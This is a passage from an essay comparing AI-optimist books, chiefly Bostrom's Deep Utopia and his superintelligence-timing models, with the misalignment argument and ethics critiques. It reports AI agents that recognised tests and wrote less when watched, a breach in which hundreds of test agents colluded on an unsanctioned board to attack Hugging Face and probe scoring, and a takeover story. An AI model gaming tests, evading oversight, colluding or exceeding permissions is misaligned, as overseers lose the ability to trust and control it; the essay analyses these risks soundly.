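Paid work is the first thing to disappear. If machines do every job better and for less than it costs to feed a worker, employers have almost no reason to hire people. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom says this would happen even if people still wanted more than they had. For example, two billionaires might both want the world's longest yacht, which only one of them can own however rich the world becomes. But neither could get a longer yacht by taking a job, because nobody would pay for his labour.

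Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast that people would become four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work. According to Bostrom, people now work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gain on consumption, partly to keep up with their neighbours. Keynes's mistake doesn't apply directly to Bostrom's scenario, because the people Keynes wrote about could always earn more by working longer.

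Bostrom considers unemployment the easier problem. According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, he points out that children and pensioners don't have jobs and that few people consider this a failure. His remedy, as the philosopher Matthew Hammerton describes it in his own review, is for schools and communities to develop a leisure culture that prepares people for a life of arts, games, nature, conversation and spirituality. Bostrom supports this part with historical cases, and Hammerton finds it persuasive, though he calls *Deep Utopia* as a whole a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment.

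Bostrom calls the harder problem *deep redundancy*. In the *post-instrumental condition*, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, even a private one. A person who wants to know Greek could have an AI edit the language into her brain. Parents might not be needed to raise children either. Arena's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that is more attentive than any parent, so "D.I.Y. parenting" would always do the child some harm. The example works only if a child gains nothing from being raised by her own parents in particular, which many people would dispute.

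Bostrom goes one step further and imagines a *plastic* world, where people can also change their own bodies, moods and desires at will.

### Training for fitness

Take a woman who runs three mornings a week. She has several reasons, and technology could remove most of them.

| Her reason for running | What makes the run unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Her job requires stamina | Machines do the job |
| She wants to be healthy and look fit | Tiny robots condition her body while she sleeps |
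| She feels cheerful afterwards | A direct change to her brain has the same effect |
| It teaches her self-discipline | She can edit her character |

Bostrom's example uses robots. EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work* uses a pill that works better than exercise to raise the question of whether anyone would still go to the gym. Some people would stop that day, which would show that they had only wanted the result.

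Others would carry on. The runner may simply like running, or she may set herself the goal of covering ten kilometres in under an hour on her own legs. Because that goal specifies the means, it requires her effort however good the technology is. Bostrom compares such goals to golf, where the aim is to get a ball into 18 holes using only a club, so carrying the ball to each hole would not count as playing. The runner may also continue because her sister wants company, or because her village has held a race every spring for a century.

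### What Bostrom thinks survives

People who worry about utopia often say that life there would be "meaningless", but they may be worried about several different losses.

| Value | Rough meaning | Threat in a solved world |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling good | None, since technology could supply it directly |
| Interest | Having something rich or new to occupy the mind | Novelty might run out in a very long life |
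| Fulfilment | Developing and using one's abilities | Machines make the abilities unnecessary |
| Purpose | A worthwhile aim that takes sustained effort | There is always an easier way to reach it |
| Meaning | A connection to something good beyond oneself | Nothing good depends on the person |

Bostrom answers these losses with what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence". The innermost is pleasure. He told Clearer Thinking that people sneer at it because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, but that it might be the most important thing of all. The second is the texture of experience, which means taking pleasure in something worthwhile, such as beauty or an important truth. Enhanced minds could appreciate art that nobody today could follow.

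Bostrom is unsure whether people would still run out of novelty. He suggests that they could learn to enjoy finer distinctions, and that some goods keep their value even when repeated. In a passage quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander, he imagines someone drinking her 162,330th cup of tea on her 200th birthday and enjoying it as much as one she drank a century earlier.

The third and fourth rings are activity for its own sake and *artificial purpose*, such as the runner's time limit. They would let people use their abilities, but some would complain that a made-up goal is not a real one. Bostrom's answer is the fifth ring, which is ties to other people and to a culture. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and he wants her to do something herself. If she handed it to a machine, Ben would not get what he wants. Bostrom admits that this bare version is "a bit hokey", but similar cases are common.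 A wedding guest who reads out a speech written by AI has not quite done what the couple asked, however good the speech is, and robots that performed a family's rituals would not be keeping up the tradition.

If people can edit their desires, though, Anna's purpose would last only as long as Ben chose to keep wanting something from her. This is less strange than it sounds, since a bride today could also decide not to mind who comes to her wedding, and her friends are still right to think that their presence matters to her.

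Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls *quiet values*, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, and the urgent needs that now take up people's attention to the sun, which hides the stars until it sets.

Meaning is the hardest of the five values to preserve. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be orientated towards the good in a way that produces value, and people whose effort is redundant could not produce any. Bostrom replies that people can also orientate themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a solved world would offer better opportunities for this than ours does. In his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", such love and appreciation can be enough for a meaningful life.

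### Alexander, Hammerton and Hanson

Scott Alexander reads the book as a series of answers to people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. Someone who rejects artificial bliss can have art, someone who finds art too passive can have sport, and someone who wants to make a difference can climb Everest because a friend needs her to. He finds the last answer gimmicky.

He also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows who has hidden talent or which training works best. If a computer could predict exactly what an athlete would lift from her genes and training plan, the result would depend on who missed the fewest sessions. He worries that religion might similarly lose its point if superintelligent people could work out which faith, if any, was true.

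His objection is stronger for spectators than for participants. Most people who enter a marathon know they will not win and can roughly predict their finishing time, but they run it anyway. Even spectators care less than one might expect about machines outclassing human players. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites e-sports, where computers easily beat people but forecasts still put revenue at nearly $11 billion by 2032.

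Alexander's favourite solution, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to have zones where utopia doesn't apply. These would restore real danger, because a climber who fell into a crevasse could die with no machine to rescue her. But someone would have to decide whether to save her if she changed her mind halfway down. Alexander suggests that the politics of settling such questions might itself give people something to do.

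Hammerton mainly complains that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh the values against each other. To know whether immense pleasure makes up for less meaning, a reader needs to know how much each contributes to a good life. He also thinks Bostrom shows that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia but doesn't defend that theory against its rivals. The book's form makes this worse, because a dean cuts off the last lecture and there is no proper conclusion.

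Bostrom wants the book to put readers in an open-minded and generous mood before they, or a government or AI company, decide what future to aim for. He told Clearer Thinking that he had not written it to defend a thesis, which explains why it has no conclusion but doesn't help anyone who has to make that decision.

A better reply is that some of the lost purpose was not worth the suffering it depended on. A nurse has a purpose because her patients are ill. If machines cured everyone, she would lose that purpose, but few people would want the illness back to restore it. Bostrom says that getting rid of the bad things in life might be reason enough to want a solved world, though the book doesn't dwell on this point. Hammerton's question then applies mainly to how good a solved world would be, and much less to whether it would be better than this one.

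The economist Robin Hanson disputes the stipulation on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that creatures like present-day people would stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world containing far more capable ones. He also thinks Bostrom's values are those of a left-leaning Western academic. Many people in the past wanted honour, victory over their enemies or countless descendants, and *Deep Utopia* would have offered them little.

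These older desires are also a problem for the stipulation because they bring back scarcity. Everyone can listen to music, but wars have losers, and descendants need land and energy. A population of 8.2 billion that grew by 1% a year would reach about 170 trillion in a thousand years, and no economy could keep making everyone richer indefinitely while the population grew at that rate. Bostrom raises this danger himself, but Bayesian Investor complains that he leaves readers unable to judge how painful the solution would be.

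Someone would have to limit such competition. Bostrom calls a world coordinated at the highest level a *singleton*. He thinks one could arise because AI makes cooperation easier or because one group becomes strong enough to impose its will. The second route would end the competition, but everyone's utopia would depend on what that group wanted.

Arena's reviewer, Ginevra Davis, doubts that the inhabitants would stay human. She expects that people who could alter their minds and bodies would do so, and might end up with concerns that no present-day reader can imagine. *Deep Utopia* is therefore weak as a forecast, but it can still help people find out what they value now, even if its scenario is unlikely. A surgeon can likewise learn something by imagining the loss of her job without expecting to lose it.

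### What the book contributes on catastrophe

Bostrom names three problems people would have to solve before reaching such a world: aligning AI, governing its use, and working out what they owe to digital minds that may be conscious. In his words, the book "just brackets all of that", so it offers no evidence that the chance of catastrophe is low. He adds that most effort should go into reaching that world rather than what comes next.

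The book is relevant to how much success would be worth. There would be little reason to run any risk to reach superintelligence if life afterward were empty. A wonderful life would give people more to gain from arriving soon, but also more to lose by failing. Arena describes a passage in which Bostrom offers a bet where the winner gets a perfect life and the loser dies, and asks what odds a reader would accept. Two years later, he tried to calculate what odds would be acceptable.

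### When to build superintelligence

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts down the gun is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

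His first model compares building it now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With ageing cured, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

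In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) summarised the paper as arguing that superintelligence is worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of extinction. That is much milder than the model's result, under which people would accept a 90% chance.

Quality of life enters the calculation too, and this is where the question of *Deep Utopia* comes in. Let L₀ and L₁ be life expectancy without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life in each case. The highest acceptable risk is then

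1 − (q₀ × L₀) ÷ (q₁ × L₁).

| Life afterwards, compared with now | Highest acceptable risk if people live 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if they live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good | 94% | None |
| Equally good | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 99% | 67% |

Gaining 1,400 years of life would justify an enormous gamble, even if the resulting utopia were fairly dreary. If medicine added only 20 years, the case for gambling would depend heavily on whether Bostrom was right about pleasure and purpose.

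The 97% figure also assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Bostrom's later models include a *discount rate*, which makes each year count slightly less than the one before. At 3%, his middle value, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice falls to 44%, assuming equal quality of life.

#### How long to wait

Developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate and m₁ the rate after success. Without discounting, the best time to launch is

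t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Under the formula, people should wait as long as another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths that year. The table applies it with Bostrom's death rates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
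| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow.

But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, while 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now. If the death rate is 0.76% and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years, depending on how quickly the death rate rises as the present population ages.

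Generations also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so for many years she would lose little by waiting. A sick 85-year-old may not live to benefit from a delay. Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason to launch sooner.

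Bostrom grants that a cure for ageing developed without superintelligence would make waiting for superintelligence much less harmful, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a cure is. Kurzweil's forecast that medicine will soon outpace ageing would therefore support waiting, if it came true before superintelligence arrived.

#### A pause at the end

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before developers have a system capable of superintelligence and a pause before they release it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after they have the system, because they can study it directly and use it to help them. He supposes that the fastest progress would last weeks or months and that good progress would continue for about a year. His motto is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for months or a few years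 once developers have the system, and in some it is best to go faster beforehand to reach that point sooner.

This advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has observed. His model of testing also assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. A system that behaved well to get released, as in step 4 of the misalignment argument, would pass more often, and its results would be weaker evidence about the danger.

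*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately counts only people who are alive now, so the loss of every future generation adds nothing to the harm of extinction. This is the paper's largest omission. In 2003 Bostrom had shown that counting future people could justify very long delays if delaying made extinction less likely. In a note above the forum version of the paper, he says that he had planned to include that analysis but might never write it, and that readers should not fixate on the specific numbers. His 97% figure therefore does not account for any value readers place on humanity continuing.

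Bostrom doesn't derive a policy from the models, partly because a badly designed pause could make things worse. A ban with an exemption for national security might move the work to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly afterward. A temporary halt could also become permanent, which he counts as a grave loss. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months, which is shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his models.

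## How the books meet the misalignment argument

Bostrom's timing models weigh the chance of catastrophe against deaths from disease and old age. The optimist books mostly don't make this comparison, and instead give reasons why the danger shouldn't stop AI development. Some of these reasons respond to a step in the misalignment argument, while others only concern what to do about the danger.

Hoffman's position in the table comes from *Superagency*, which develops the case he began in *Impromptu*. The last column lists where each author states their position, because an interview remark commits an author less than a chapter does.

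| Book | 1. AI surpasses people | 2. Training misses the intended goals | 3. Wrong goals lead to power-seeking | 4. AI hides its goals | 5. Building it too early risks extinction | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superagency* | Leaves open | Disputes: users find the faults | Reports it as others' fear | Not mentioned | Disputes: holding back is worse | Introduction, interviews |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Accepts | Accepts much of it | Disputes: people merge with AI | Touches on it | Disputes: AI also improves defences | "Peril", extract in *Time* |
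| *Co-Intelligence* | One of four futures | Accepts for today's AI | Retells the paper-clip story | Not mentioned | Grants it, then sets it aside | Second and last chapters |
| *Co-Existence* | Leaves open | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Touches on it at the end | Publisher's summary, interviews |
| *Deep Utopia* | Assumes it | Assumes it solved | Assumes it away | Assumes it away | Assumes it away | The book's premise |
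| *We Are as Gods* | Accepts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Blames human folly instead | Publisher's summary, interviews |
| *Brave New Words* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposes a pause | Khan's 2023 TED Talk |
| *AI for Good* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Grants unspecified risks | Reviews, a 2026 event |

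Step 4 gets the least attention. Kurzweil (2024) comes closest to addressing it in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his book. He sees promise in research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to make an AI give all the relevant information it has instead of the answers people seem to want. He expects the problem to grow as systems become more powerful.

Few of these authors seriously dispute step 2 either. None of them describes a way to give an AI a chosen goal and check that the AI has it, so most of their disagreement with the pessimists is about step 5.

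Hoffman often pictures the danger as a hostile robot from a film, though step 3 doesn't require one. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future* he describes doomers as people who fear either a "Terminator robot scenario" or human misuse of AI. In Marketplace's *"Superagency" explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025) he calls killer robots arising by accident a "very remote possibility".

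Urban Lehner, a former *Wall Street Journal* editor, liked *Superagency* but complained in a review republished by Asia Times that Hoffman and Beato never say how serious the "Terminator" risk is. He also doubted that innovation alone could keep it at bay. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in a blurb for the book that he disagreed with some of its main arguments but hoped they were right.

### Wide use will reveal faults in time

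Hoffman and Beato reply to step 2 with their case for iterative deployment. In its strongest form, the argument is that developers release a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, and use what they learn from one to help with the next. Nobody would then have to repair a superintelligence after releasing it.

Slow adoption of AI would leave more time to deal with misalignment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points out that organisations predicting crime or child maltreatment still mostly use decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research long before a court or hospital adopts it. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that publishes a podcast on AI risk, reports OpenAI's claim that its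 agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker AI would carry over to more powerful systems. As Kraus explains, they think an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so earlier successes prove little. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions beforehand, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something.

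Kraus objects that the two authors never explain why the break should be so clean. They may expect a sudden jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If ability rises gradually, methods that worked on one system may need only modest changes for the next.

The reply therefore depends on gradual progress and on systems that behave the same way in tests as they do afterwards. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging on the second point. 80,000 Hours reports that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a summary by an organisation worried about AI, not the testers' own report.

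Testing could still be useful even if a system recognised half the tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous hidden goal. A system with such a goal misbehaves in one in five of the tests it doesn't recognise and behaves well in the rest. A safe system always behaves well. The table shows what a developer learns from 20 tests without any misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Chance that a dangerous system passes all 20 | Chance that a system that passed is dangerous |
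|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Half, at random | 12% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

In the middle row, testing still greatly reduces the danger. But the AI probably doesn't recognise tests at random. A test that offers it the chance to do something terrible may look less like ordinary work than other tests do, so the AI may recognise the most important tests most often. The developer's situation would then be closer to the bottom row.

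### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

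The breach supports a weak form of step 3. Breaking into another company was useful for an ordinary aim connected with a test, and hundreds of agents did it without permission. In Thorstad's terms, this is evidence that some AI agents will seek power that nobody gave them, but not that they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

An optimist can fairly say that iteration worked here. The damage was limited, investigators found the cause, and OpenAI paused some of its training to improve its safeguards. But the test itself caused the harm, and the victim disclosed the attack before the developer identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

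The breach also bears on Kraus's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume society will sleepwalk into superintelligence. The two had written that humanity is not great at responding to shocks. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a conference of AI researchers, executives and activists where the breach seemed to have been a turning point. One leader of an AI company said it had substantially increased his concern that the companies would lose control. People have responded to this shock, though so far with more concern than binding rules.

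### Merger removes the opponent

Kurzweil answers step 3 by predicting that people will merge with AI, though his own dates leave years in which AI would be smarter than people and still separate from them. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he adds an argument that doesn't depend on brain implants. He writes that every step towards superintelligence must win "market acceptance", so developers have strong incentives to make AI that solves people's problems. He argues that AI will reflect human values because it grows out of the human economy.

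This reply to step 2 is more plausible than the merger, because companies already lose customers when their chatbots behave badly. Kraus similarly objects to comparing training with evolution, because evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, add a test and change course, and no companies that had to make useful products and obey the law.

But customers can select only for what they can judge. Kurzweil writes that people won't fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, just as the best Go player could not fully grasp the strategy of a far stronger program. Customers would then reward an AI that only seemed to have good goals as much as one that had them. Armies are customers too, and Kurzweil expects military powers to race for superintelligence, which he says makes them more likely to neglect alignment.

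Merging humans with AI would work only if it happened before AI became dangerous and the human part stayed in charge. Kurzweil asks where human decisions will be made once most thinking is nonbiological. He concedes that merger does not replace alignment by concluding that people should concentrate on making AI safe and aligned rather than rely on the unstable distinction between humans and AI.

One reader who shares the safety critics' concerns recommended *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The reader's only objection was that its chapter "Peril" acknowledges the dangers but does not address the arguments of those who consider them grave, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom on AI and the biologist Kevin Esvelt on bioterrorism. The objection is reasonable, because "Peril" accepts inner misalignment as a risk and the pessimists' main claim is that nobody knows how to fix it.

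### AI will help make AI safe

Kurzweil also expects AI to "radically enhance" people's ability to deal with the threats it creates. Kraus considers AI's help with alignment research perhaps the most important reason for optimism. This reply addresses step 2. In its best form, developers only need to align a system slightly better than people at safety research. That system then aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so nobody has to align a superintelligence directly.

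Yudkowsky and Soares answer that seeing a problem is different from fixing it, and that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this last claim rather bold. People can often check an answer they could not have found, such as a mathematical proof, but it is much harder to check a claim about how a future superintelligence will behave.

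In an Anthropic study published in August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten target failures. This is some evidence for the optimists and a good sign that AI can already do useful safety work. Still, ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on similar problems, and mitigating a failure may not eliminate it. The study also began with known targets, while step 4 concerns failures nobody has noticed.

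Small risks can add up over a series of systems. Suppose that each system has a 95% chance of aligning its successor correctly, and that no later system repairs an earlier mistake. The chance that the tenth successor is still aligned is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

If each of ten independent steps has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. At 90% per step, it falls to about 35%. An honest system might find a mistake in an earlier system's work, which would improve these odds, but a dishonest system could hide the mistake.

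So the first AI helper has to be honest, people have to be able to check enough of its work, and safety research has to keep up with research that makes AI more powerful. The last condition is hard to meet because the same AI can do both kinds of research. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A friend of Pariser's at a major AI company told him that the companies all have a plan for the next 14 months, but "nobody has a reasonable plan after that".

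Anthropic rates the misalignment risk of its own model Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". A developer knows its model better than outsiders do, but it can still be wrong about it. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that Epic's sepsis model had seemed highly accurate in internal tests but did very badly in Michigan. More importantly, a low risk today is compatible with the misalignment argument. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about hypothetical future systems, not any kind that exists now.

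### A pause would hand the lead to others

Hoffman and Beato warn that if a careful developer stops, a careless one will build superintelligence instead. This is an objection only to step 5. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, Hoffman adds that the surest way to prevent a bad future is to build a better one that makes the bad one harder to bring about.

A little algebra shows when this reasoning works. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer continues without pausing, and c the lower risk if it pauses first and still gets there before anyone else. Let b be the risk if a rival overtakes it, and s the chance that this happens because of the pause. Pausing reduces the total risk when

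s × b + (1 − s) × c < a, so s < (a − c) ÷ (b − c).

The figures below are invented.

| Risk without a pause (a) | Risk after a pause (c) | Risk if a rival wins (b) | Pause if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 97% | 71% |

Hoffman's reply is strong in the first row, where the rival is much more dangerous than the careful developer. It is also strong if the careful developer would learn nothing during a pause, because pausing then has no benefit. In the last row, nobody is good at alignment, so it matters little who wins. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the world is in roughly this position, which is why they put "anyone" in their title. To argue that the race is worth winning, Hoffman needs to show that a careful developer could largely avoid the failure in step 2.

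Kraus describes their plan as an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. They do not propose that one company or country stop alone, so the objection about rivals applies only if some rivals refuse to join or manage to cheat.

Competition makes restraint harder. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Beijing denounced Amodei's call to slow down as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook". Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, considers Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect", but he grants that the risks are real and that the industry is not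 taking enough care.

Some measures would slow the race without stopping it. One speaker at Pariser's conference suggested barring companies from using a model for their own AI research until it had been public for some months. This would reduce the advantage of using each new model immediately to build the next. The rule would need enforcement, and a country outside the scheme could ignore it.

The optimists' views on restraint are less consistent than this reply suggests. Kurzweil says it is very difficult to restrict AI development, but his main reason for hope is that humanity has refrained from nuclear war. That restraint came partly from treaties between rivals. In *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Hoffman said society should not necessarily allow bots to operate autonomously while their safety was uncertain. People Matters, reviewing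 *Superagency*, argued that the failure of earlier attempts to pause AI might show a collective failure to take it seriously, rather than prove Hoffman and Beato right.

Hoffman makes a better point about the risk of delay. He told Marketplace that only AI could detect a severe pandemic and produce vaccines fast enough, so precautions against killer robots could increase another existential risk. A pause that left existing models in use, as 80,000 Hours suggests, would increase that risk only if detecting pandemics and producing vaccines required more powerful models. More powerful models might also help someone create a pandemic, so it is unclear whether a pause would raise or lower the risk overall.

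### The risk is too uncertain to guide action

Hoffman argues that pessimists and optimists are both bad at foreseeing the future. The best case for this reply is that the misalignment argument has several uncertain steps and no direct precedent, while a long pause would certainly delay some benefits. The reply challenges confidence in all five steps but does not refute any of them.

Kraus makes this objection more precise. He says the case for doom depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people do before superintelligence arrives. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares settle any of these questions, and he thinks it was premature for Yudkowsky to say that a journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. But he adds that the same uncertainty also counts against being confident that AI will turn out to be safe.

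Someone unsure of a probability still has to use some average of the possibilities. If they think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, they should act as if it were 10.5%. Uncertainty would justify ignoring the danger only if nearly all the plausible estimates were tiny, or if the drawbacks of every available precaution outweighed its benefits.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this reasoning against the philosopher William MacAskill. It argues that nobody can be more than 90% confident that everything necessary will go right, so racing to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answers that Yudkowsky and Soares claim far more than this, and that he favours a wide range of safety measures over a single one. A reader who accepts a 10% risk therefore has good reason to act but must still choose between a ban and less drastic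 measures.

*IABIED Book Review*, whose title abbreviates that of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that researchers who don't know how hard alignment is should start with methods that work if it is easy, then extend them to harder cases, and run experiments to find out how hard it is. It calls this "eat[ing] marginal probability". The approach is sensible as long as the experiments are safe and produce answers before superintelligence is built.

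### Talk of extinction disempowers readers and hides nearer harms

Mollick disputes none of the argument's steps and grants that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he thinks readers should concentrate on futures they can influence. *Living and working with AI* (Wink, 2024) quotes his advice in *Co-Intelligence* to worry about "many small catastrophes" instead of one giant apocalypse.

Fatalism is dangerous. Amodei calls the conviction that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief", presumably because people who expect to fail stop trying. But he says this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI and how to defeat them. The danger of fatalism is a reason to discuss extinction soberly rather than avoid the subject.

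Mollick's reply works only if ordinary readers can't affect the risk, or if discussing it draws effort away from nearer problems. One safety-minded reviewer of *Co-Intelligence* accepted that a book can't cover everything but rejected Mollick's reason, writing that it would be odd for a book on air pollution and wildfires to leave out climate change because the subject was disempowering. Mollick urges readers to get involved in less dramatic AI issues so that others don't decide their future for them. The reviewer saw no reason why readers could influence those issues but not catastrophic risk, since many of the same companies are responsible for both.

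Rose was more sympathetic and called Mollick's short-term focus "not-unreasonable", because the forecasts he cites run to 2100. But 2100 is only the end of the period they cover, so a catastrophe in 2030 would count too.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines also count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Cory Doctorow's 2026 book on AI, goes further by treating both kinds of harm as parts of the same subject. Pariser reports that more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. They did not find the subject too disempowering to act on, though they have more influence than most of Mollick's readers.

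### Whether misaligned AI would win

The optimist books make little use of one of the better objections, which is that a misaligned AI might try to take over and fail. This challenges the link between steps 3 and 5. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and laboratories could stop Sable at several points, and cheap AI models could monitor it for signs of malice.

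A defender of the misalignment argument can answer that a capable enough system would get around each obstacle. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which collects historical analogies for AI risk, argues that an agent with a decisive lead could make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. The objection is therefore strongest when the AI is only moderately more capable than people and would still need time to build its own weapons or laboratories.

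Kraus also suggests that billions of other AI agents might help people stop a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. The Hugging Face breach supports their reply, since supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and more than half of them joined the attack. But those agents came from one company and were taking the same test. Agents from rival developers, with different training and instructions, might be less likely to cooperate.

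## Ethics critics on power, labour and who decides

Safety critics worry mainly about AI that escapes its makers' control. Ethics critics focus on present harm, labour, inequality and corporate power, so they also worry about AI that does exactly what its owners want. A company could use such a system to cut jobs or monitor workers more closely. The ethics critics' objections to the optimist books therefore apply even if nobody builds superintelligence.

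### Access and control

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato define agency as the power to choose and act for oneself, and so influence one's own life. People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* asks whether they mistake convenience for empowerment, since many people seem to use AI to hand decisions over rather than make them. The review also finds little in the book about how AI might concentrate wealth and power, or how social-media platforms manipulated their users for profit. Social media is a good test of the definition because billions of people can choose what to post, but the companies decide who sees it.

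Hoffman and Beato reply that people take part in AI's development by using it. They write that regulators and experts cannot meticulously design the future, and that society discovers it collectively. Customers do have some influence, because they can complain about a product or switch to another. But AI also affects people who are not its customers. A job applicant cannot switch products when an employer's software rejects their CV. People Matters mentions the legal case over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. A court can hear such a case even if the people bringing it have never used the product.

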